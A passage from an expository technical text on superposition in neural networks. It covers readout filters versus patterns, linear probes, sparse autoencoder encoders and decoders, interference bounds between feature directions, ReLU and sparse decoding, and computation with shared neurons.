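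In a simple example, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the brain signal, so the filter is (1, -1), while the pattern is (1, 0). The filter doesn't show where the signal occurs, because its weights are equally large for both channels although the second contains no brain signal. In another example, two classes differ only in their average on the first channel, but the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first to cancel noise the channels share. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone.

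Haufe and colleagues also prove how to get from a filter to its pattern. For a single filter v, the pattern is

a = Cov(h) v / Var(v · h),

where Cov(h) is the covariance matrix of the states. Each entry of a is the covariance of one coordinate of the state with the reading, divided by the reading's variance.

We can check this on the pair of directions at 60 degrees. If the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, Cov(h) = W W^T, which has rows (5/4, √3/4) and (√3/4, 3/4). Multiplying it by v_1 = (1, -1/√3) gives

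(5/4 - 1/4, √3/4 - √3/4) = (1, 0) = w_1.

The reading has variance 1, so the division changes nothing. In general, W^T v_1 picks out feature 1 because v_1 reads it exactly, and multiplying by W then gives that feature's direction.

The formula gives the pattern of whatever the filter reads, which need not be the intended feature. If we apply it to the tied readout vector w_1, the result is proportional to w_1 + w_2/2, which is 19 degrees from w_1, because the tied reading contains half of feature 2. Correlated features cause a similar error even when the filter is perfect. If the two features have a correlation of 0.5, the pattern for v_1 is also w_1 + w_2/2. This is the mixture that a difference of means contains, and it arises for the same reason. Haufe and colleagues give a version for several filters at once,

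A = Cov(h) V Cov(V^T h)^(-1),

which does recover w_1 and w_2 separately, but it requires a good filter for every correlated feature.

Another limitation is that many filters share a pattern. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) points out that the pattern depends on the filter only through its readings. Two filters with nearly the same readings therefore have nearly the same pattern, even if they weight very different parts of the data or ignore whole regions of a brain image. A pattern describes how the states vary with the reading, but it does not show which coordinates the filter relied on.

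The filter and the pattern point in the same direction if the coordinates of the state are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The triangle meets this condition because its W W^T is 1.5 times the identity matrix, so its best readout vectors were only shorter versions of the feature directions. In language models, a few coordinates of the state can vary far more than the rest, so the condition does not hold.

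### Linear probes

A linear probe is a readout vector that researchers fit to states with known labels. Its weights are a filter, and recent measurements suggest that they can be far from the corresponding pattern. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took states from runs in which a model reasoned step by step and copied them, one at a time, into runs in which it had to answer directly. They trained probes to predict from a state whether the copy would lead to the right answer. Across 150 probes on two models, the median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B (angles of about 73 and 77 degrees). Random vectors in spaces of several thousand dimensions would have cosines much closer to zero, but the weights are still a poor estimate of the direction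 in which the two groups of states differ.

The weights were also less stable than the patterns. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine similarity between their weights was 0.82 for LLaMA and 0.84 for Qwen, while for the patterns it was 0.99.

The patterns had a median cosine of 0.99 with the difference between the average states of the two groups. This is weaker confirmation than it may appear, because Haufe and colleagues show that the agreement follows algebraically for a probe fitted by ordinary least squares, and these probes used a related method.

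*Pretty Linear Liars* gives a reason why probe weights stray so far. In this paper, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) describe the state by its coordinates along its principal directions, which are orthogonal directions chosen so that the coordinates are uncorrelated. If c_k is the covariance of coordinate k with the target and s_k is its variance, a probe fitted to n states puts the weight

c_k / (s_k + λ/n)

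on direction k. The constant λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights, as in ridge regression, and λ = 0 gives ordinary least squares.

Suppose one direction has variance 1 and covariance 0.5 with the target, and another has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the second direction's weight is 20 times as large even though the state hardly varies along it. With a penalty of λ/n = 0.01, the weights are about 0.5 and 0.1.

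A probe sometimes needs a large weight on a direction of low variance. This happens when it must exactly read two features whose directions are at a small angle, because the states vary little in the direction along which the features differ. But a large weight can also arise by chance. In a sample of n states, a direction unrelated to the target still has a small covariance with it, and the probe divides that covariance by a tiny variance. As the penalty λ grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances c_k. By the formula of Haufe and colleagues, these covariances give the direction of the pattern for a least-squares probe, so increasing the penalty gradually turns a filter into a pattern.

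Emneby and colleagues tested this on a four-layer transformer that predicts symbols from a simple random process, where they could compute the correct belief about the process after each sequence. For comparison, they also searched for directions by their effect on the output rather than by how well they predict the target. The larger of the two angles between the plane this search found and the plane spanned by the least-squares probe was 89.8 degrees, compared with 28.9 degrees for the ridge probe. Yet the least-squares probe predicted the beliefs with about one-fortieth of the ridge probe's squared error. Sampling noise cannot be the cause, because the data contained every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. They do not explain where the small covariances come from.

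They found a similar gap when they probed Llama-2-7B for people's years of birth. Edits along the least-squares direction worked no better than making no edit. They chose λ by how well the edits worked on the same data, so the ridge results look somewhat better than they would in ordinary use. Still, the experiments are good evidence that a vector can read a feature accurately without being anywhere near the directions the network uses.

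Probes that correct for covariance also differ from those that don't in what else they pick up. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines whether Llama-3.1-8B will follow the system's instruction or the user's when they conflict. A difference of means, the same difference corrected for covariance within the two groups, and a logistic classifier all separated the outcomes. Only the difference-of-means reading also varied with the largest remaining source of variation in the model's states. The comparison is imperfect because the three results come from different layers.

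If the encoding is known, one can construct a probe without fitting it to labels. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) does this for sequences of digits and for short sentences. It models the state as a linear function of a sum in which each item is multiplied by a vector for its position. It then inverts that function with a pseudoinverse and extracts the item at a given position. These probes were largely as accurate as trained ones, and both kinds were less accurate at the same positions. This suggests that trained probes, at least in these simple cases, work much like the untied readout W(W^T W)^+.

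### Encoder and decoder vectors of an SAE

In a sparse autoencoder, each latent's encoder vector is a filter and its decoder direction is a pattern. Haufe and colleagues show that their formula for A also gives the matrix that reconstructs the data from the readings with the least squared error. Training pushes the autoencoder's decoder towards the same solution, with latent values in place of the readings, although constraints on the decoder's length and penalties on the latent values can shift the result. The decoder direction therefore describes what a latent contributes to the state.

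In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) studied what happens when a latent's encoder and decoder vectors must be equal and when they can differ. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents, about 40 of them active at a time, on states of the small language model Pythia-160M. In the most constrained version, the encoder was the transpose of the decoder, all vectors had length one, and there was no bias. Such an encoder can return the best values for a set of active latents only if the interference among them cancels. If their values vary freely, the decoder directions in the set must be orthogonal. In the trained SAEs, pairs of latents that were often and strongly active together had overlaps that were near zero or somewhat negative.

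When the encoder had its own weights, the decoder directions in these pairs tended to have positive dot products (the off-diagonal entries of W^T W). But the dot product of one latent's encoder vector with the other's decoder direction (an off-diagonal entry of V^T W) stayed near zero, as in the exact readout of the 60-degree pair.

With 16,384 latents in a much smaller space, V^T W still cannot be the identity matrix. The encoder can come close for the latents active on one input, because there are only about 40 of them and the decoder directions of so few latents can be linearly independent. When they are, an exact readout exists for that set. A different set needs different readout vectors, but the encoder has only one vector per latent, so each vector has to be a compromise between sets. Costa and Tolooshams show the tendency across pairs of latents, not an exact readout for every set.

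They also trained versions that kept the encoder vector along the decoder direction but allowed a bias or a different length. A bias can cancel the average interference a latent receives when active, but not the variation from one input to the next. Changing the length can also compensate for the average. For example, if a latent's average value is 2 when active and the average interference is +0.5, an encoder vector of length 0.8 brings the average reading back to 2. The learned biases and lengths were close to those this reasoning predicts, though the match was looser for two of the four types of SAE.

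These results all concern SAE latents and don't establish whether those latents correspond to the model's own features. They do show that comparing decoder directions alone can overstate how much the latents interfere with each other's readings.

### Choosing a different dot product

In the last layer of a language model, the vector that measures a concept can also differ from the vector that changes it. The model scores each possible next word by the dot product of its final state with that word's output vector. The output vector of "queen" minus that of "king" is therefore a readout vector for whether the next word is female or male. To change the next word's gender without changing, say, whether it is English or French, the vector added to the state must be orthogonal to the readout vector for language. It need not point along the readout vector for gender. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis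 and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) treats these as two representations of one concept, one on the output side for measuring it and one on the input side for changing it.

They connect the two with a "causal inner product", which replaces the ordinary dot product and makes concepts that can vary independently orthogonal. They estimate it from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary. This choice assumes something about how concepts vary across words, and other choices are possible.

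The 60-degree pair illustrates such a replacement, using the covariance of the states instead of that of the output vectors. Let the product of two vectors x and y be x^T Cov(h)^(-1) y. Since Cov(h) v_2 = w_2, the product of w_1 and w_2 is w_1 · v_2 = 0, so the two directions are orthogonal under this product. Multiplying each by Cov(h)^(-1) gives its exact readout vector. Their overlap of 1/2 depends on using the ordinary dot product, and a later layer can remove it with suitable weights. No inner product removes every overlap among more than m directions, because mutually orthogonal nonzero vectors are linearly independent and there can be at most m of them.

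## When readout succeeds despite interference

A feature is readable if its readings when it is active can be told apart from its readings when it is inactive. If a feature's value is always 0 or 1, and its readings match that value when no other feature is active, then a threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer whenever the interference is smaller than 0.5 in size. Interference of 0.2, for example, changes the readings from 0 and 1 to 0.2 and 1.2, which are wrong as estimates of the value but still on the correct side of the threshold. The distance from the undisturbed readings to the threshold is the margin, and the readout works as long as the interference is smaller than the margin.

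### Interference between random directions

Suppose that the feature directions are independent random vectors of length one and that the readout is tied. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so the squared overlap of two random directions is 1/m on average. An overlap is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its typical size is 1/√m. If k other features are active with value 1, the interference is the sum of k such overlaps. Their variances add up to k/m, so the typical size of the interference (its standard deviation) is

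√(k/m).

It grows with the square root of k because positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel.

Let m = 4,096, so that a typical overlap is 1/64. With 16 active features, the typical interference is 0.0625, and a threshold of 0.5 is 8 standard deviations away. With 64 active features, the typical interference is 0.125, and the threshold is 4 standard deviations away. The interference is roughly normally distributed, so it exceeds its mean by more than 4 standard deviations with a probability of about 0.00003. With 64 active features, about 32 of a million inactive features would therefore have readouts above 0.5 on each input. With 16, we would expect fewer than one such false reading in a billion inputs.

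The readout of an active feature can also fall below the threshold, but with only 64 active features, this happens on about one input in 500. False readings are much more common, so raising the threshold reduces the total number of errors. At a threshold of 0.6, the expected number of false readings per input falls from 32 to 0.8, while the expected number of missed features rises from 0.002 to 0.04.

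A linear readout can have a poor R² and still have an excellent margin, so this example is consistent with the earlier result that linear readouts do badly when d is much larger than m. The tied readings here have an average squared error of 1/64 per feature. Always guessing zero has an error of 0.000064, because 64 features in a million are active, so the R² of the tied readings is about -243. Nearly all of their error comes from small nonzero readings of inactive features. If we replace each reading above 0.6 with 1 and every other reading with 0, the R² rises to about 0.99.

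The estimate assumes that the overlaps of the active features with w_i have independent signs. Random directions ensure this if the choice of active features does not depend on the directions. Training could break this independence, and overlaps with the same sign would add up instead of cancelling. In general, the typical interference is the square root of the sum of the squared feature values, divided by √m, so a single feature with value 10 disturbs a reading as much as 100 features with value 1.

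Researchers have long used the same arithmetic in hyperdimensional computing, which stores a set of symbols as the sum of high-dimensional random vectors. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) describes retrieval from such a sum as telling apart two normal distributions, one of readings for the correct symbol ("hit") and one of readings for all other symbols ("reject"). If exactly one of a million candidates is present, one can choose the candidate with the highest reading without using a threshold. With interference of 0.125, this choice is wrong less than 1% of the time.

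*Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) finds that the information one can retrieve from such sums grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, up to about 0.5 bits per dimension. Specifying 64 features out of a million takes about 980 bits, or 0.24 bits per dimension when m = 4,096, so the example above is within that limit.

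### Guarantees for every combination of features

Typical interference says little about the worst combination of active features. For that, let μ be the size of the largest overlap between any two of the directions, which still have length one. If at most k features are active, with values between -1 and 1, the interference on any reading is at most kμ. The condition

kμ ≤ ε

therefore guarantees that every tied reading is within ε of the true value.

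*A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing, 2020) uses this to derive a rule for reading out sets. When up to k features are active, each with value 1, the readout is at least 1 - kμ for an active feature and at most kμ for an inactive one. If μ is below 1/(2k), a threshold of 0.5 identifies every such set without error.

The Welch bound from the first section limits how small μ can be. It follows from the minimum total squared overlap, d(d - m)/m. This total covers d(d - 1) ordered pairs, so the average squared overlap is at least (d - m)/(m(d - 1)). The largest squared overlap is at least the average, so μ is at least the square root of this bound. When d is much larger than m, that square root is close to 1/√m, the typical overlap of random directions. Careful placement therefore cannot reduce the typical overlap much below that of random directions,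 although it can reduce the rare large overlaps.

For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is about 0.0156. Even an arrangement that reached it would satisfy μ < 1/(2k) only up to k = 32. For random directions, the largest of the half a trillion overlaps is about 0.11, so the condition holds only up to k = 4. Yet by the earlier estimate, the same directions almost never give a false reading with 16 active features. The guarantee is much weaker because it allows for an input whose active features all have the largest overlap with w_i, with the same sign.

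The difference also shows in the required width. Thomas and colleagues derive one bound for random directions that cover every possible set and another for random directions that cover any one set chosen in advance. The width grows with k² in the bound for every set and with k in the bound for one set, and both bounds depend only logarithmically on d. Here is what they give for a million features and a 1% chance that the random directions fail:

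| Active features (k) | Dimensions to cover every set | Dimensions to cover one given set |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 66,000 | 2,400 |
| 64 | 1,060,000 | 9,800 |

(The numbers for one given set only rule out false readings of inactive features.) At k = 64, covering every set takes more dimensions than there are features, so one could give each feature its own dimension instead. These widths are sufficient but may not be necessary. If the inputs are chosen independently of the directions, covering a given set 99% of the time means readout fails on about 1% of inputs on average. That failure rate is acceptable for many purposes, though an adversary who knew the directions could look for the inputs that fail.

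### The width that one linear map needs

The condition kμ ≤ ε applies to a tied readout, and a better choice of readout vectors might need far fewer dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* shows that it cannot help much if the readout has to work on every input. The paper asks for the smallest m at which some directions W and some readout vectors V read every feature to within ε, on every input with at most k active features and values between -1 and 1. For a fixed ε, a width proportional to

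k² log d

is enough, and a width proportional to

(k² / log k) log(d/k)

is necessary. The lower bound assumes that d is large compared with k³/ε². Doubling the number of active features thus roughly quadruples the width, while doubling the width at a fixed k roughly squares the number of features it can hold. This makes superposition very efficient in the number of stored features and rather inefficient in the number that are active together.

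The upper bound comes from random directions with a tied readout. Each coordinate of each direction is set to 1/√m or -1/√m at random. The probability that a given pair of directions has an overlap larger than ε/k falls exponentially with mε²/k², and there are about d²/2 pairs. Once m is somewhat more than 4k² ln(d)/ε², probably no pair's overlap exceeds ε/k, so k active features add at most ε of interference to a readout.

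The lower bound has to rule out every choice of W and V. The argument uses the matrix V^T W, whose entry (i, j) is the effect of feature j on the reading of feature i:

1. The matrix has rank at most m, and its diagonal entries are close to 1, because each feature must read correctly when it is active alone.
2. By a theorem of the mathematician Noga Alon, a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If m is too small, some off-diagonal entry is therefore larger than ε/k in size.
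3. This also holds within every group of about d/(4k) features, so large entries occur throughout the matrix. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that some row i has at least 2k of them.
4. At least k of these entries have the same sign. If those k features are active with value 1 and feature i is inactive, the reading of feature i is off by more than ε.

This argument doesn't require overlapping feature directions to interfere. In fact, the paper constructs accurate readouts for directions that are nearly parallel. In a simplified version, take nearly orthogonal unit vectors c_i and two more unit vectors a and b that are orthogonal to each other and to every c_i. Let

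w_i = c_i + 3a and v_i = c_i + 3b.

Then v_i · w_j = c_i · c_j, so the readings are as good as those of the nearly orthogonal vectors, even though any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9 and each feature's direction has a cosine of only 0.1 with its own readout vector. However, the readout vectors have a squared length of 10, so they pick up ten times as much noise variance. The paper also proves that such arrangements are impossible if all the vectors have lengths close to 1 and ε is small.

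The result gives little information about average error because its lower bound relies on finding one bad combination of k features, which may never occur in the data. In the example with 64 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the directions do not meet the worst-case condition, but a threshold still reads almost every feature correctly on a typical input. The theorem also leaves the constants unspecified, so we cannot use it to calculate how many features a particular layer can hold.

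The bound also does not cover all nonlinear decoders. Shi and colleagues contrast it with sparse optimisation, which searches for a small set of active features that explains the state and can succeed with a width proportional to k log(d/k). However, the bound still applies when a bias and a ReLU are added to each linear reading. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves the same lower bound for features with values 0 and 1 when the readout only has to identify which features are active. An increasing function preserves the order of the readings, so if it separates active from inactive cases, a threshold on the linear reading would too. The large gain in R² from a threshold therefore comes from reducing the average error, and the worst cases remain.

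### Alternating and simultaneous interference

Besides the amount of interference, it matters whether the disturbed feature is itself active. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) distinguish two cases for a pair of features A and B. In alternating interference, only one is active, and the network has to detect that the other is not. In simultaneous interference, both are active, and the network has to detect both without treating the combination as, say, A at twice its usual strength.

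Suppose that both features have values 0 or 1 and directions of length one. With a tied readout, the reading of A depends on their overlap as follows:

| Active features | Overlap 1/2 | Overlap -1/2 | Overlap -1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 1/2 | -1/2 | -1 |
| A only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 3/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Alternating interference is the difference between the readings for "B only" and "neither". A threshold can remove it in all three columns, because the reading for "A only" is always higher than the reading for "B only". Simultaneous interference is the difference between the readings for "A only" and "A and B", which should count as the same. At an overlap of 1/2, a threshold between 1/2 and 1 treats them the same, but a ReLU still outputs a larger number when both features are active. At an overlap of -1, "A and B" gives the same reading as "neither", so no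 function of this reading can separate them.

If two features are each independently active with probability p, exactly one is active with probability 2p(1 - p), and both are active with probability p². The frequency of alternating interference is therefore of order p, and that of simultaneous interference is of order p². Nanda points out in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that for an antipodal pair with p = 0.01, sharing the dimension is useful on about 2% of inputs and does serious damage on only 0.01%.

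Alternating interference is much more common, yet it is the kind that sparse toy networks tolerate. Gurnee and colleagues explain this by comparing how the costs change with p. The benefit of representing a feature is proportional to how often the feature occurs, so we can write it as bp. Let the cost of alternating interference be ap and that of simultaneous interference sp². Sharing a dimension is then worthwhile if

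b - a - sp > 0.

As p falls, the harm from simultaneous interference becomes negligible, but a and b stay the same. Sparsity alone cannot make sharing worthwhile if the harm from alternating interference exceeds the benefit of representing the feature.

This explains why the linear model of Elhage and colleagues dropped its extra features however sparse they were. In the earlier example of two features stored as +1 and -1 in one dimension, reading them linearly as h and -h gives an expected squared error of 2p, which is always worse than the p from dropping one feature. A ReLU removes the interference when only one feature is active, leaving an expected error of 2p² from inputs where both are active.

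Elhage and colleagues make a similar argument for any number of features by splitting the expected loss according to how many are active. As features become rarer, inputs with at most one active feature come to dominate the loss. With 20 features and p = 0.01, exactly one feature is active on 16.5% of inputs, and two or more are active on 1.7%. At p = 0.001, the figures are 2% and 0.02%.

This version of the argument does not carry over directly to language models, where dozens of SAE latents are active on almost every token even though each one is rarely active. The reading of an inactive feature then contains many small disturbances, and whether their sum stays within the margin depends on √(k/m) rather than p alone. The pairwise argument still applies to the few features with a large overlap. Elhage and colleagues found that in their toy networks, each feature often interfered with only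 a few others, which makes it less likely that several large disturbances add up.

Even rare features can interfere often if they are correlated. If A and B are each active on 1% of inputs, but B is active on half of the inputs with A, both are active on 0.5% of inputs, 50 times as often as if they were independent. According to Gurnee and colleagues, large overlaps in toy models tend to occur between features that are rarely active together rather than between correlated features.

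Mutually exclusive features are the extreme case, because no two are active at once and so interference from several features cannot add up. If each feature is either 0 or 1 and there is no noise, any number of them fit in two dimensions. For example, if 100 features are assigned unit directions spaced evenly around a circle, the active feature reads 1 and its two neighbours read 0.998. A threshold of 0.999 picks out the active feature, but noise of just over 0.001 can cause an error.

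Gurnee and colleagues looked for a real example in Pythia, a family of language models. These models split text into tokens and have to recognise when two tokens form a compound such as "social security". Only one two-token sequence can end at any given token, so these features are mutually exclusive. The researchers tested 21 compound words and found many neurons that responded to a given compound but not to its two words in other combinations. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated sequences, sometimes more strongly than to the compound. But when they summed the activations of three such neurons from one layer, the total for "social security" was almost always higher than for any other token combination they observed. The neurons all respond to the compound but have different unrelated triggers, so only the compound activates all three.

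This is good evidence that a margin exists in a trained model even when neurons are heavily shared. It is weaker evidence about how the model reads the feature, because the researchers chose the neurons and the sum. Compound words are also an unusually favourable case. Gurnee and colleagues expect features with continuous values to be harder to store in superposition, because a small value of one feature can look like interference from a large value of another. Even a true-or-false feature, such as whether a text is in French, may behave like a continuous one if the model has to build it up from many weak clues. They point out that toy models with continuous features rarely put more than five in two dimensions, while a toy model that memorised binary features fitted in many more. But the memorised features were also mutually exclusive, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference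 comes from their being binary.

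## Removing interference with thresholds, sparse decoding and later layers

A ReLU replaces negative readings with zero, so it removes any interference that pushes the reading of an absent feature below zero. Two small examples from Shi and colleagues show how much this helps and where it stops working.

### The ReLU readout

Take again the two binary features that share one dimension, each independently active with probability p. The state is

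h = f_1 - f_2.

The best linear readout of feature 1 is h/2 + p. It returns 1/2 + p if only feature 1 is active and p - 1/2 if only feature 2 is active, so when both features are rare, it is off by almost 1/2 whenever exactly one is active. Its R² is 1/2 at any sparsity.

Reading feature 1 as ReLU(h) and feature 2 as ReLU(-h) fails only when both are active and cancel out. Each feature thus has a squared error of 1 with probability p², and its variance is p(1 - p), so

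R² = 1 - p²/(p(1 - p)) = 1 - p/(1 - p).

Suppose two independent features are stored in opposite directions along one dimension, and each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A readout that sets negative values to zero explains 0.89 of each feature's variance at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01. It fails when both features are active, because they cancel and both read as 0. Above p = 1/3, this happens so often that the linear readout is better. Features with continuous values usually cancel only partly, so the error is milder. If the values are 0.9 and 0.3, the state is 0.6, and the readings are 0.6 and 0.

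In the triangle of directions at 120 degrees, a ReLU after the tied readout gives the following:

| Values of features 1, 2 and 3 | Tied readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, -1/2, -1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, -1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is read out exactly, whatever its positive value. Two active features with value 1 are each read out as 1/2. If all three are active with equal values, the state is the same as if none were. Inputs with two or three active features are rare at p = 0.01, so the R² is still about 0.995, compared with 2/3 for the best linear readout.

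The errors in the second and third rows have different causes. When two features are active, a better decoder can recover their exact values from the state. Each tied reading equals 3/2 times the feature's value minus half the sum of all three values. That sum is the same for all three readings, so subtracting the lowest reading from each removes it, and multiplying by 2/3 then corrects the scale. The readings 1/2, 1/2 and -1 become 1, 1 and 0. This method is exact whenever no value is negative and at least one feature is absent.

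No decoder can correct the third row, because two different inputs produce the same state. Adding the same amount to all three values never changes h, so three equal values produce the same h as three zeros, however large they are.

### A negative bias

The triangle suits a ReLU because all its overlaps are negative. Positive overlaps produce positive false readings, which a ReLU lets through unless a negative bias first shifts them to zero or below. If features A and B have an overlap of 0.2 and only B is active, with value 1, the tied reading of A is 0.2. A bias of -0.2 reduces that reading to 0.

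The same bias also reduces the true readings of A. A value of 1 reads as 0.8, and a value of 0.15 reads as 0. Multiplying the output by 1.25 restores the value 1, but 0.6 reads as 0.5 and 0.15 still reads as 0. When A is active alone, a bias and a rescaling can therefore give the correct reading if A is always either 0 or 1, but if A is continuous, they can correct only one nonzero value.

Rescaling also amplifies the remaining interference. In the earlier example, a million features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions, 64 of them are active at value 1, and the typical interference is 0.125. A bias of -0.5 sets the readings of all but about 32 inactive features to zero and lowers an active feature's reading from 1 to 0.5. Doubling the output restores that reading to 1 but also doubles its typical error to 0.25. The R² is then about 0.94, compared with -243 for the tied linear readings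 and about 0.99 for a hard threshold.

Two ReLUs together can approximate a hard threshold. The function

5 ReLU(x - 0.4) - 5 ReLU(x - 0.6)

is 0 for readings up to 0.4, 1 for readings from 0.6 upwards, and rises in a straight line in between. It rounds a disturbed reading of a binary feature to the correct value as long as the interference is at most 0.4. The cost is two neurons per feature, which a layer with fewer neurons than features cannot afford for all of them.

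### Sparse decoding

A ReLU readout computes each feature's value from that feature's reading alone, whereas sparse decoding computes all the values together. It searches for the list of values f with the fewest nonzero entries that satisfies Wf = h. Trying every set of active features would take far too long, so a common method, basis pursuit, minimises the sum of the absolute values instead, which a computer can do efficiently.

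For this to work, different sparse lists must produce different states. Suppose two lists, each with at most k nonzero values, produce the same state. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero values, and W maps it to zero. So different lists of this kind always produce different states if and only if every set of 2k directions is linearly independent. In the triangle, any two directions are independent but all three are not, so the condition holds for k = 1 but not for k = 2. For example, the values (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, -1) give the same state. The decoder above that handled two active features could distinguish these lists only because it allowed no negative values, which excludes the second list.

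Basis pursuit needs a stronger condition called restricted isometry, which requires the squared length of Wf to be close to that of f for every sufficiently sparse f. Two directions with a cosine of 0.9 violate it badly. If f is 1 for one of them and -1 for the other, its squared length is 2, but that of Wf is only 0.2. Small overlaps between pairs are not enough, however. The triangle keeps the largest overlap between three directions in a plane as small as possible, but different values of f can still produce the same state.

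When the condition holds, as it does with high probability for suitable random directions, a width of order

k log(d/k)

is enough to recover every list of k values exactly. Doubling the number of active features then roughly doubles the width, whereas it roughly quadruples the width that a single linear map needs. Shi and colleagues caution that one has to check the condition before applying this guarantee to a trained network, since nothing forces training to choose suitable directions. The guarantee also assumes that the decoder knows W and that the state contains nothing besides the sum of features.

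### Why an SAE encoder falls short

The encoder of a standard SAE makes only one pass over the state, so it cannot find one feature, subtract that feature's contribution and then read the others again. An example in the plane shows what this costs:

- w_A = (1, 0)
- w_B = (0, 1)
- w_C = (0.6, 0.8)

Suppose that exactly one of the three features is active, with any positive value. Sparse decoding always succeeds, because the state lies along the direction of the active feature and no other, but a one-pass encoder cannot read C correctly. Its output for C must stay at zero when only A or only B is active, however large the value, so the readout vector for C cannot have a positive dot product with w_A or w_B. Since w_C is 0.6 w_A + 0.8 w_B, its dot product with that readout vector cannot be positive either, and the encoder always reads C as zero.

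If the value is always 1, a bias removes the interference. The tied readings of C are then 0.6, 0.8 and 1 for the three possible inputs, and a bias of -0.8 with a factor of 5 turns them into 0, 0 and 1. But if C had a value of 0.9, it would read as 0.5. Some SAEs keep only a fixed number of the largest readings. Keeping only the largest would pick the right feature here, but these SAEs still wouldn't subtract what one feature adds to another's reading. For example, in the triangle with features 1 and 2 active, keeping the two largest tied readings gives 1/2 and 1/2.

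Sparse decoding can also fail in this example. If A has value 0.6 and B has value 0.8, the state is exactly w_C, and the decoder returns C alone because that uses fewer features. The decoder is reliable only if such combinations are rare.

A layer of the network is limited in much the same way as the SAE encoder, because it also applies one linear map followed by a nonlinearity. Sparse decoding therefore shows what information a state contains, while a one-pass readout is closer to what the next layer can use, though several layers in succession could use more of that information.

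### Computing with shared neurons

So far the aim has been to get stored values back. A network also has to compute new features from them, often with fewer neurons than new features. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, study the simplest interesting case, the AND of two binary features, which is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. One neuron can compute it as

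ReLU(f_1 + f_2 - 1).

A million features form about half a trillion pairs, too many to give each pair its own neuron. In the paper's construction, each neuron instead receives a random subset of the features, each with weight 1, and has a bias of -1, so it outputs zero unless at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of features 1 and 2, one averages all the neurons that receive both.

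Suppose 100 neurons receive both feature 1 and feature 2, and 3 of them also receive one other active feature. If features 1 and 2 are both active, 97 neurons output 1 and 3 output 2, so the average is 1.03. If only feature 1 is active, 97 output 0 and 3 output 1, so the average is 0.03. The interference is small because few features are active and the random subsets overlap little.

For a fixed k and a fixed error, the width needed grows only as a power of log d when each input feature has its own coordinate. When the inputs are in superposition, the paper's theorem gives a width of about √d, up to logarithmic factors (its abstract states the larger d^(2/3)). Both results concern very large d. As Shi and colleagues point out, the power in the first case is the eighth, and (log_2 d)^8 is about 25 billion when d is one million.

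Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights allows a linear readout of every pairwise AND. Finding the AND of two concepts with a probe in a trained model is therefore weak evidence that the model learned to compute it, and even weaker evidence that the model uses it.

A layer with a low average error can also get at least one output wrong on most inputs. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) reports that this can happen even when the expected share of wrong outputs is below 10^-21, if the number of outputs is enormous. For example, if a layer computes a trillion outputs and gets one wrong on every input, its error rate is 10^-12, but it never gets every output right. Whether one wrong output matters depends on what the following layers do with it.

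### Why errors accumulate over layers

Suppose each reading that enters an AND is off by up to ε. The sum f_1 + f_2 - 1 can then be off by 2ε, and so can the output. If the outputs feed another layer of ANDs, the error can double again. An initial error of 0.05 can reach 0.8 after four layers, which is beyond the 0.5 at which a threshold fails. Each layer also writes its outputs along overlapping directions, which adds new interference.

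Hänni and colleagues show that even when a threshold separates active from inactive cases for each of two features, a further layer of neurons may be unable to make their AND separable, because the margins can be arbitrarily small. They therefore require every reading to be within ε of 0 or 1 on every input, and they alternate the computing layers with layers that correct errors.

A correction layer rounds each feature's reading to 0 or 1. If every reading is close enough to its correct value, rounding restores the exact values, and the layer then writes these along the feature directions again. The resulting state contains new interference but none of the error from earlier layers. Since there are more features than neurons, the corrections for different features have to share neurons, which limits how much error the layer can correct.

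*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) restates that, for a fixed k and up to logarithmic factors, a computing layer of width m leaves an error of about 1/√m, and a correction layer for d features can correct an error of up to about m^(1/4)/√d. The computing layer's error can therefore be corrected as long as d is below about m^(3/2). This matches the main result of Hänni and colleagues, that a deep network of width m can emulate a logical circuit of width m^(3/2), again up to logarithmic factors. According to Shi and colleagues, the argument for deep circuits is a proof sketch, and the network may fail on a negligible fraction of inputs.

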